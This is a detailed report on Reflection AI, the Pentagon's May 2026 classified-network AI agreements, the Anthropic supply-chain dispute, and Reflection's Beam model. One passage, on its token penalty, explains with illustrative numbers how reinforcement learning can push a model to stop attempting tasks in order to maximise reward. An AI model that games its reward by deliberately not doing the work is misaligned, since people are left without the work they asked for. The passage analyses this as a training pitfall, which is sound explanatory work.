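# Reflection AI and the Pentagon's May 2026 classified-network agreements

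## What did the Pentagon announce on 1 May 2026?

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with seven technology companies to put their artificial intelligence on its classified computer networks. The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection AI. Oracle joined the list a few hours later. Most are very large companies, but Reflection was a two-year-old New York startup that had not yet released a model of its own.

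Most people call the department the Pentagon, after its headquarters. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, and that name appears in official documents from September 2025 on.

The agreements mainly concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text. The models can then answer questions, summarise documents, write computer code and, with access to other software, carry out whole tasks. Pentagon staff already used them for unclassified work on a platform called GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first supplier for classified work. By the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was trying to drop Anthropic as a supplier, and the May agreements are hard to understand without knowing about that dispute.

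### The terms of the announcement

The War Department's press release named seven companies on the morning of 1 May. The office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer later posted on X that Oracle had agreed to join, and the amended release now names all eight. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), which the outlet updated twice that afternoon, records the order of events.

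The release says the companies' systems will be on the classified networks for "lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that this standard was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Under this standard, the military may use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier adds no limits of its own.

The Pentagon says it wants the models to pull data together faster, help staff understand situations and help troops make decisions. It links these aims to the three parts of its AI Acceleration Strategy: warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", meaning administrative work. These purposes are broad enough to cover both a tool that condenses intelligence reports and one that helps a commander choose between targets.

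The Pentagon said it signed so many companies at once to prevent "AI vendor lock", in which a customer has built so much around one supplier's product that switching is too expensive. It plans to avoid this by using a varied set of AI systems from what it calls the American technology stack. At the end of the release, it ties American leadership in AI to domestic developers who allow the "full and effective use" of their models. Anthropic is also a domestic developer, so the condition about use is probably aimed at it.

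The Pentagon grades its cloud systems (computing that a provider runs in data centres and users reach over a network) by "Impact Level", with higher numbers for more sensitive information. GenAI.mil started at Impact Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified material. Impact Level 6, or IL6, is for information classified up to secret. Breaking Defense describes Impact Level 7, or IL7, as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In a same-day Deutsche Welle article, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, Martin (2026) correctly describes secret as the middle of three American classification levels, between confidential and top secret, but places both IL6 and IL7 at secret or below, which is true only of IL6. The release covers both levels for all eight companies, so on paper Reflection got the same access as Google or OpenAI.

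The Pentagon did not publish the contracts, give prices, or say what each company would supply or when the models would arrive on the networks. Breaking Defense could not establish whether it was paying the companies at all. The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", although they include a chip designer, a database and cloud company, and a startup with no model on the market. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, has since reported on contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, but they concern the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, not Reflection.

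A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details, but did not say which. The eight companies were described in headlines as "cleared" by the Pentagon, but they were at quite different stages, and the term did not mean that anyone was using their models on a classified network yet. Before an analyst can use a listed company's model there, the company needs at least a signed contract, a finished model and a working installation inside the network. In May Reflection did not have a finished model, and nobody outside could tell whether it had a signed contract.

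Delays of this kind are ordinary even where secrecy matters less. Around the time of the announcement, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, told Federal News Network that more models should reach GenAI.mil within a few months and that the office meant to extend the platform to IL6 and IL7. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform on 31 August. Both were already finished and widely used products, but they arrived four months after the announcement.

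### Closed models, open weights and infrastructure

What sets Reflection apart from the other names is the kind of model it set out to make, and that takes some explaining.

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model predicts text well. To run the model, a computer combines the weights with the user's text and calculates the reply piece by piece. Anyone with the file and strong enough hardware can do this without the developer's help, so it matters a great deal who gets the file.

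OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, which makes them closed models. The customer sends text to a service that the developer or a cloud partner hosts, and gets text back. The developer can update the model, change what it refuses to do, look for misuse or cut a customer off.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so a customer can download it, run it on its own machines, train it further on its own data and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The developer has no practical way to take it back. Officials and reporters often call such models "open source", and many did so with Reflection's. Properly used, that term means that the training data and the code needed to rebuild the model from scratch are also available. Developers of open-weight models often keep both private.

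The contrast between open-weight and closed models is weaker on a classified network. The maker of a closed model cannot serve it to secret users over the public internet, so a copy has to sit inside the government's protected systems. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model and had no back door into it once it was in place. Its usage policy was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce. The maker of a closed model still has a say over the contract terms and over the next version. An open-weight developer gives up much of the second kind of leverage for any model it has already published,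 though it can still decline to publish another.

With these terms, the eight companies fall into rough groups. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, used the same categories on CNBC on the day of the announcement: open-source, proprietary and infrastructure suppliers. He placed only Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, both under infrastructure. The other six placements are inferred from what the companies sell.

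OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make closed models. OpenAI has the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Google has Gemini, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle rent out computing power in data centres, which a model on a classified network needs to run. Reflection develops open-weight models. Nvidia is harder to classify. It designs most of the chips that AI runs on, which would make it an infrastructure company, but it also publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron and is one of Reflection's backers. The Pentagon did not say which Nvidia products it wanted.

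Google and OpenAI also fit more than one category. Google runs a large cloud business, and both companies have published smaller open-weight models alongside their closed ones. But Reflection was the only one of the eight companies whose business plan depended on open weights.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. It ran on classified networks as part of Maven, a military data system built by the software company Palantir. Anthropic held a top secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited certain applications throughout this period, and Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seen the restrictions as a security risk.

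The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision, and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, he had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The companies on the May list presumably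 accepted some version of it, but nobody can check the wording without the contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign companies that might spy or commit sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it. Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised in early March.

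This left the Pentagon six months to phase out and replace the model it relied on most in classified work. In September, Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes hands so often, and that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. The Pentagon had relied on one supplier for some time, and it announced eight new agreements nine weeks after breaking with that supplier. The dispute seems to have prompted the search for replacements, and the wish for variety shaped what came next.

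Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged the designation under a defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in Lin's court in San Francisco. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision, so both rulings can stand at once. By the Pentagon's announcement on 1 May, Lin had temporarily suspended the first designation. The D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the second, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

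Lin permanently struck down the first designation on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She was struck by how the government's reasons changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim, and the government instead cited the risk of a sabotaged update. The day after the designation became final, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

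By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The case depended largely on the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which covers acts that "sabotage", insert unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that these words imply ill intent, but the majority held that the definition covers a company's actions regardless of motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the words as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce limits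 that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) repeats her warning on behalf of technology vendors generally. CCIA, an industry group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the warning applies to any AI company that sells to the Pentagon with conditions attached.

As of early December 2026, one designation is void and the other is in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court has not yet answered. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete win would not put Claude back on the classified networks, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

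## Who founded Reflection AI, and who pays for it?

Reflection was the youngest and least known of the suppliers the Pentagon turned to after Anthropic. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou founded Reflection in March 2024 after leaving the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Laskin is the chief executive, and Antonoglou is the president and chief technology officer.

Both men specialise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding what works. Antonoglou joined DeepMind in 2012 as one of its founding engineers. He worked on AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and later led the development of MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games without being given the rules. Sequoia Capital, an early investor, writes in *Partnering with Reflection* that the two met while working on Gemini. Antonoglou led Gemini's post-training,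 the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. Laskin was in charge of its reward models, which score another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones.

### From coding agents to open weights

Reflection began by building coding agents, programs that complete software tasks without supervision, and later became an open-weight company. According to Sequoia, the agents would begin with chores such as tidying old code, writing tests and fixing security holes. Code suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run a program and check whether it works, which gives the training a clear reward. In March 2025, after a year out of public view, the company announced that it would first build an excellent coding agent, then apply the same method to other work done on a computer. Anthropic had released its own coding agent, Claude Code, a month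 earlier.

In October 2025 the company changed its pitch, announcing, "We're building frontier open intelligence accessible to all." ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) Antonoglou explained the change to Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter. He said reinforcement learning improves a model that is already strong, so a company needs a powerful base model to start from. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, and he saw no other Western open model good enough, so Reflection would have to build its own, a general model for agents rather than one for coding alone.

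This only partly explains the decision, because Reflection could have done its reinforcement learning on a strong open base model from China, such as one of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's Qwen. Laskin gave the other half of the reason when he announced the funding that paid for the change. "DeepSeek and Qwen and all these models are our wake-up call," he said, warning that otherwise someone other than America would set the world's standard for AI. The decision also had a commercial side. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* (2025) notes that many companies and governments avoid Chinese models for fear of legal trouble, which leaves room for a Western model of similar quality.

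Reflection promised to publish its models' weights but keep its training data and most of its training methods private. Meta and the French company Mistral do much the same. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also publishes the data and code for its OLMo models. Reflection kept to its policy when it released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. The release included tools for running and customising the model but not the full training data or the means to repeat the training. Antonoglou argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect it. That is true of a model's behaviour, but outsiders cannot check the data Beam was trained on.

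The new plan was also much more expensive. A company that sells coding agents can bring in revenue while it improves them. When Turing Post asked about applications in early 2026, Antonoglou replied, "The focus right now is just to build the models." The newsletter thought the change might be rational but called it dangerous, because it put Reflection in competition with companies that had more computing power, more data and products already on sale.

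### The funding rounds

| When | Money raised | Valuation | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public March 2025 | $130 million (a $25 million seed round and a $105 million Series A) | About $545 million | Sequoia, Lightspeed, CRV, Reid Hoffman, Alexandr Wang |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | Nvidia, DST Global, 1789 Capital, Disruptive, B Capital, Citi, Eric Schmidt, Eric Yuan and earlier backers |
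| Spring 2026, probably May | $2.5 billion, not announced by the company | $25 billion before the new money, $27.5 billion after | JPMorgan, according to press reports |

The company's valuation rose about fifteenfold between March and October 2025, before it had released any model. Biswas, writing for Reuters, took the starting figure of $545 million from PitchBook, a database of private companies.

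Reports from September 2025 give different figures for the second round. Bloomberg Law's *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (2025) reported that Nvidia was leading a $1 billion round at a valuation of more than $4.5 billion. Nvidia was putting in $500 million, with $100 million each from DST Global and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Three weeks later, Reflection announced a $2 billion raise at an $8 billion valuation. These were probably two stages of one round that grew, so adding the two figures would probably count the first $1 billion twice. DefiLlama (2026), a financial data site, splits the round into $1 billion on 2 October and $1.21 billion on 4 December.

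Reflection's fundraising in the spring of 2026 is harder to establish. On 25 March the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was in talks to raise $2.5 billion at a "pre-money" valuation of $25 billion, meaning its value to investors before they put in the new money (Poddar, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown*). Laskin gave the same valuation on CNBC on 23 April, but according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), he said the company was still raising the money.

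Several trackers now treat the round as finished, but they disagree about when it closed. Sacra's company profile, *Reflection AI*, and FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, both date it to March. Laskin's remark in April makes March look too early, and DefiLlama's date of 11 May fits better. Reflection does not seem to have announced a closing itself, so the evidence is second-hand, but the round most likely closed in May for about $2.5 billion. Within ten weeks of then, the company had signed computing contracts worth several times what it had raised in 2025, which also supports this conclusion.

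If the May date is right, Reflection received the money ten days after the Pentagon put the company on its list. The money brought Reflection's total raised to about $4.63 billion.

Reflection AI grew from about 60 staff in October 2025 to about 230 by July 2026, by FutureSearch's count. It spends most of its money on computers.

### The computing bill

Reflection rents the computers it trains its models on. On 22 June 2026 it announced a contract with SpaceX, which had become a large supplier of rented computing power. The contract covers Nvidia GB300 systems, made for training and running large models, at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Reflection pays $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion over 42 months. Reuters' *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026) reports that CNBC gave this total after seeing the contract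 materials.

Either side can leave the $6.3 billion deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Reflection's firm commitment is therefore only about six months, or roughly $900 million. The clause protects Reflection if its funding runs out, but it also lets SpaceX take the machines back if another customer offers more. Anthropic and Google also rent from SpaceX.

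The second contract, from 14 July, is with the cloud company Nebius and is worth more than $1 billion. Its length is not public, so the monthly cost is uncertain. $1 billion comes to about $83 million a month over one year, or about $24 million a month over 42 months, the length of the SpaceX contract. Together the two contracts would cost Reflection between $175 million and $235 million a month. The SpaceX contract alone costs around $650,000 a month per Reflection employee.

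Reflection's revenue is not public, but there are reasons to think it is small. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, and Reflection's hosted version of Beam was free to use, within daily limits, during its public test. The company expects to earn its money from large businesses that build on its models and from governments that want sovereign AI, meaning systems they can run and control themselves. It has agreements with the Pentagon and the Department of Energy and plans for a data centre in South Korea, but FutureSearch found that none of these deals had a price attached.

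FutureSearch's central forecast is that Reflection will be earning at a rate of $60 million a year by the end of 2027. That is $5 million a month, or one-thirtieth of the SpaceX bill. Even the top of its range, $380 million a year, would cover only about a fifth of the bill. These are one forecaster's estimates for a company with almost no sales record, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But revenue could be several times the central forecast and still fall far short of the bill.

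For now, investors pay for Reflection, and they will have to pay more. Over its full term, the SpaceX contract would cost more than the company has raised in total. At the monthly rates above, $4.63 billion would last 20 to 26 months from July 2026, even if Reflection had spent nothing before then and paid no salaries. The company needs a large new source of money by 2028 at the latest, and probably well before.

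### Nvidia and SpaceX

Two of the companies on the Pentagon's list have a direct financial interest in Reflection. Nvidia is its best-known backer. Nvidia's reported investment rose from $500 million in September 2025 to $800 million by June 2026, about a sixth of all the money Reflection has raised. At the October 2025 valuation, $800 million would have bought a tenth of the company. *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026) reports that Antonoglou, in a January 2026 interview at Davos, spoke of a close partnership between the two companies. SpaceX is Reflection's largest known supplier, but that contract came seven weeks after the Pentagon's announcement, so it cannot have been public when officials drew up the list.

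Some of the money goes in a circle. Nvidia invests in Reflection, Reflection pays SpaceX for computing, and SpaceX has bought the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's $800 million would cover a little over five months of Reflection's SpaceX bill. Axios describes this arrangement as typical of the AI boom, in which the biggest companies are often each other's investors, suppliers and customers. The three companies are also rivals, since Nvidia and SpaceX have their own models.

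The eight companies are not fully independent of each other, which matters because the Pentagon wants to avoid vendor lock. SpaceX could, on three months' notice, cut off access to computers that Reflection needs to train its next model. The Pentagon could keep using any weights it already had, but it would have to look elsewhere for a better version.

On 10 October 2026, five days after Reflection announced Beam, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in the company or buy it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, Nvidia could also supply more chips, or hire Reflection's staff and license its technology. The latter, known as an "acqui-hire", might avoid a long review by competition regulators. Bloomberg's own source mentioned only more investment or computing power and said the two sides had agreed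 no terms, so the Financial Times is the only source for a possible full purchase.

Even an acqui-hire might draw antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia had already made a similar deal with the chip startup Groq, licensing its technology and hiring its two top executives, and the New York Times reported in September that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid an antitrust review. That same month, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the website where Reflection and most other open-weight developers publish their models. If Nvidia also bought Reflection, it would own both the developer and its main distribution channel.

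The Financial Times' sources said an agreement was possible within weeks, but none seems to have followed. According to Turing Post's updated profile, the October reports did not amount to a completed deal, and in late November DefiLlama still listed the May round as Reflection's most recent.

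## What had Reflection built by May 2026, and what has it released since?

On the day of the Pentagon's announcement, Reflection had one product, a coding agent called Asimov that ran on other companies' models at launch. The company had no public model of its own and had missed its first target date for releasing one. Its first model, Beam, came out five and a half months after the announcement.

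### Asimov and the missed dates

Reflection launched Asimov in July 2025. The company originally planned to build agents that write code, but Asimov mainly explains it. Engineers at large companies spend a lot of time working out what old code does and why a colleague wrote it that way, and the answers are often scattered across design documents, chat messages and bug reports. Asimov indexes these sources alongside the code and answers questions about them.

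Most tools of this kind first pick out a few passages that look relevant, and the model reasons only about those. Reflection wanted Asimov to read much more before narrowing anything down. According to *RL for Autonomous Coding*, AI Engineer's conference page for a talk by a Reflection researcher, Asimov used several search agents that could each read a very long stretch of material. They passed their findings to another agent, which read much less at a time and put together the answer.

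At launch, all of these agents ran on third-party models. An agent like Asimov is software built around a model, so the launch version could have worked on a classified network only if another supplier's model was already there. Asimov was also hard to access. When Turing Post tried to join the waiting list in March 2026, the link led to a blog post from October 2025.

In 2025, Reflection announced software for training its own models. It first aimed to release a model in early 2026, but that target slipped, according to FutureSearch. From February the company promised a model "later this year", and Antonoglou was still saying that in July. Reflection's Hugging Face page had no models in March and still had none in August, so there was no public model on 1 May.

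It is unclear whether Pentagon officials saw an unreleased Reflection model. The Pentagon's release mentions no test of one, and officials are very unlikely to have seen Beam, given the timing. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*, reports that Reflection trained Beam on the Nvidia machines it rents from SpaceX. Those machines came online in June, according to FutureSearch's timeline, and the main training took about two months. If Deutscher is right about the machines, the run that produced Beam had not started when the Pentagon drew up its list.

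Reflection first trained a small prototype and then a series of larger ones, and some of these prototypes may have existed by May. Reflection may have privately shown one to officials, but they would have learned little from it about a model that the company had not yet trained.

### Beam's design

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and let a select group of users try it while the company finished its safety tests. It published the weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model for free. The day before, Meta had released a larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on stricter terms. Products built on Meta's model must display its name, and companies with more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

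Beam handles only text, so it cannot interpret photographs or satellite images. Its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with about 501 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and it uses about 23 billion of them for each token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of the model consist of separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them, which may differ from one token to the next.

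This design aims to provide much of the benefit of a very large model at a fraction of the running cost. Beam uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token. Each active parameter requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Beam needs about 47 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about a trillion, or 21 times as many.

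Beam's memory requirement does not shrink in the same way, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The machine has to keep all 501 billion parameters in memory, which makes Beam demanding to install.

Beam is a mid-sized model by current standards. Antonoglou calls it one of the "workhorse" models, the fast ones developers use for everyday coding and agent work. A larger model may follow. FutureSearch cites a report in The Information that Reflection planned a first model in 2026 and a larger version in early 2027.

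### How Reflection trained it

Reflection first pretrained the model, teaching it to predict text, on 23.8 trillion tokens from the public web and commercial sources. The data included a lot of software code, and Reflection wrote a separate filter for each programming language to remove poor-quality files. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. A shorter stage, called midtraining, then extended the model's context window and improved its reasoning.

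Reinforcement learning was the last and largest stage. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks on 10,500 GB300 chips, an average of about 41 attempts per second.

Reflection believes this was one of the largest such runs by any open-weight developer. Reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million chip-hours, at least 1.7 times as many as pretraining, which took at most 4.1 million. That emphasis fits the founders' background in reinforcement learning.

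Reflection gave its model sandboxes, isolated computing environments where it could run programs without damaging anything as it learned to code. The system set up each sandbox for a task and then discarded it. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion of them, including those for evaluations and side experiments, on ordinary processors rented from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. At the peak, it used 883,006 virtual processors.

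Runs of this size break often. Deutscher counts 71 errors, with a median recovery time of eight minutes. Training can also go wrong without a visible crash. One piece of software runs the model to produce the attempts, and another updates the weights. If the two calculate even slightly different results from the same weights, the updates no longer match what the model did, and its quality can suffer. Reflection's engineers put particular effort into preventing these mismatches.

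The company also reported behaviour it had not trained for directly. Beam got better at browsing the web although its training included no browsing tasks. Deutscher lists web search among the tasks in the sandboxes, however, so the claim may apply only to browsing in a narrow sense. When Beam had web access, it learned to question other AI models and to read documents with text-recognition tools, which partly makes up for its being text-only. These workarounds would be available on a classified network only if the Pentagon installed similar tools there.

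### The penalty on tokens

Reflection's main selling point for Beam is that it finishes tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size. Models that reason at length often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes them expensive to run. To limit this cost, Reflection reduced Beam's reward during reinforcement learning when it used unnecessary tokens.

Antonoglou told Marshall that a team that does this "naively" gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task". To see why, suppose that a solved task earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens used deducts 0.02 points (these numbers are illustrative, not Reflection's). A serious attempt takes 30,000 tokens, so it loses 0.6 points. If the model solves 40% of its tasks early in training, a serious attempt scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while giving up after a few words scores about zero. Training favours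 the higher score, so it pushes the model towards giving up. Once the model has stopped trying, it no longer produces the successes that could teach it otherwise.

With these numbers, trying is worthwhile only if the model succeeds more than 60% of the time. Above that rate, the penalty starts to work as intended. A model that solves 90% of its tasks earns 0.3 points per attempt and can raise that to 0.7 by doing the same work in 10,000 tokens.

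Antonoglou's solution was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which he said teaches a model to be both successful and brief. That makes sense for a model already past the threshold. More training would not help one that had stopped attempting the tasks, so Reflection probably also did something else, such as starting with a mild penalty or applying it only to successful attempts.

For a customer, the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Marshall compares two imaginary models. The first charges $1 per million tokens and needs 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, which comes to 3 cents. The second charges $2 per million but needs only 10,000 tokens, which comes to 2 cents, a third less despite the higher price per token.

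This holds only if both models fix the bug. If the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 50%, each successful fix costs 3.3 cents with the first and 4 cents with the second, not counting the time people spend finding the failures. A customer that runs Beam on its own machines doesn't pay per token, but short answers still help because the same chips can serve more users.

### Reflection's own benchmark scores

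Reflection compared Beam mainly with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reported that Beam was competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks and close to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. It acknowledged that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more capable than Beam.

Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, gives some of the company's benchmark figures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Beam scored 80.1 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, Beam scored 80.9 and Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, scored 77.6.

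Reflection's boldest claim is that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with three to four times less computing. The company called this an approximate comparison, not a measurement. It estimates the computing per token from a model's active parameters, so the claimed saving combines fewer active parameters with fewer tokens. If GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, like its successor GLM-5.3, each of its tokens takes about 1.7 times as much computing as one of Beam's. Beam would then have to use about half as many tokens to account for the rest of the saving.

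Reflection also published a chart of scores against tokens used. It covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and a small Meta model called Muse Glimmer. The chart omits DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for efficiency, so readers can't use it to check Antonoglou's claim to Marshall that Beam compares well with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Muse Spark Open came out too late to be included. Neither it nor Beam matches the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to each company's own scores.

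### Artificial Analysis's scores

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs every model through the same tests and combines the results into one index. Its figures are less favorable to Beam than Reflection's own, but they support the claim about efficiency. The table combines scores from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as of 24 November 2026 with figures from two of the firm's other pages. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, covers GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B, and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* gives the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

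| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 | 35.7 | $3.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 | 30.1 | – |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 | 24.2 | $1.18 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 25 | 6.3 | $2.02 |
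| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 | 29.3 | – |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 | 1.8 | $0.28 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 12 | 4.2 | $2.19 |

Beam scored 18, tying with K2 Horizon, from the Institute of Foundation Models, for 41st place on the leaderboard, which includes closed models. Among open-weight models, it ranked tenth at best. The table includes five of the open-weight models that scored higher, and there were at least four others: Tencent's Hy4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, InclusionAI's Ling 3.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4.

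Scores from different dates are also hard to compare because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests. When Beam came out in October it scored 30, and FutureSearch ranked it tenth among open-weight models, 16 points behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46. Beam has not got worse since then, but Artificial Analysis has moved to a harder index, which lowered MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score to 30. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists the nine tests in the current version, 5.0.2, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, a later version of the test on which Reflection reported its 80.1.

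The index used yet another scale in August, when the programmer Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2. The same Qwen model now scores 20, two points ahead of Beam, though it has only about a twentieth of Beam's total parameters. The scores suggest that Beam and GLM-5.2 are fairly close, as Reflection claimed, but the comparison is rough because the tests changed in between.

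Beam's advantage is speed. It averages 1.8 minutes per task, against about half an hour for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B, and only two models on Artificial Analysis's list were faster on 2 December. The firm calculates this time from the number of tokens a model writes and how fast it writes them. Faster hosting could explain part of the gap, but Beam probably also writes fewer tokens. GLM-5.3 writes about 66 tokens per second, or roughly 119,000 per task. Even at four times that speed, Beam would write fewer than 30,000 in 1.8 minutes.

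Antonoglou told Marshall that "you don't give up anything" by training a model to be brief. The index can't confirm this, because Beam might have scored higher if it had reasoned for longer. Measuring the difference would require a version trained without the penalty. A cheap answer in two minutes may be more useful than a slightly better one in thirty for routine work, but the case for the higher-scoring models is stronger on hard problems where a mistake would have serious consequences.

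### What came with the weights

Reflection published the weights in a standard version and in "quantized" versions, which store each number less precisely. The quantized versions take up less memory and run more efficiently, but lose some quality.

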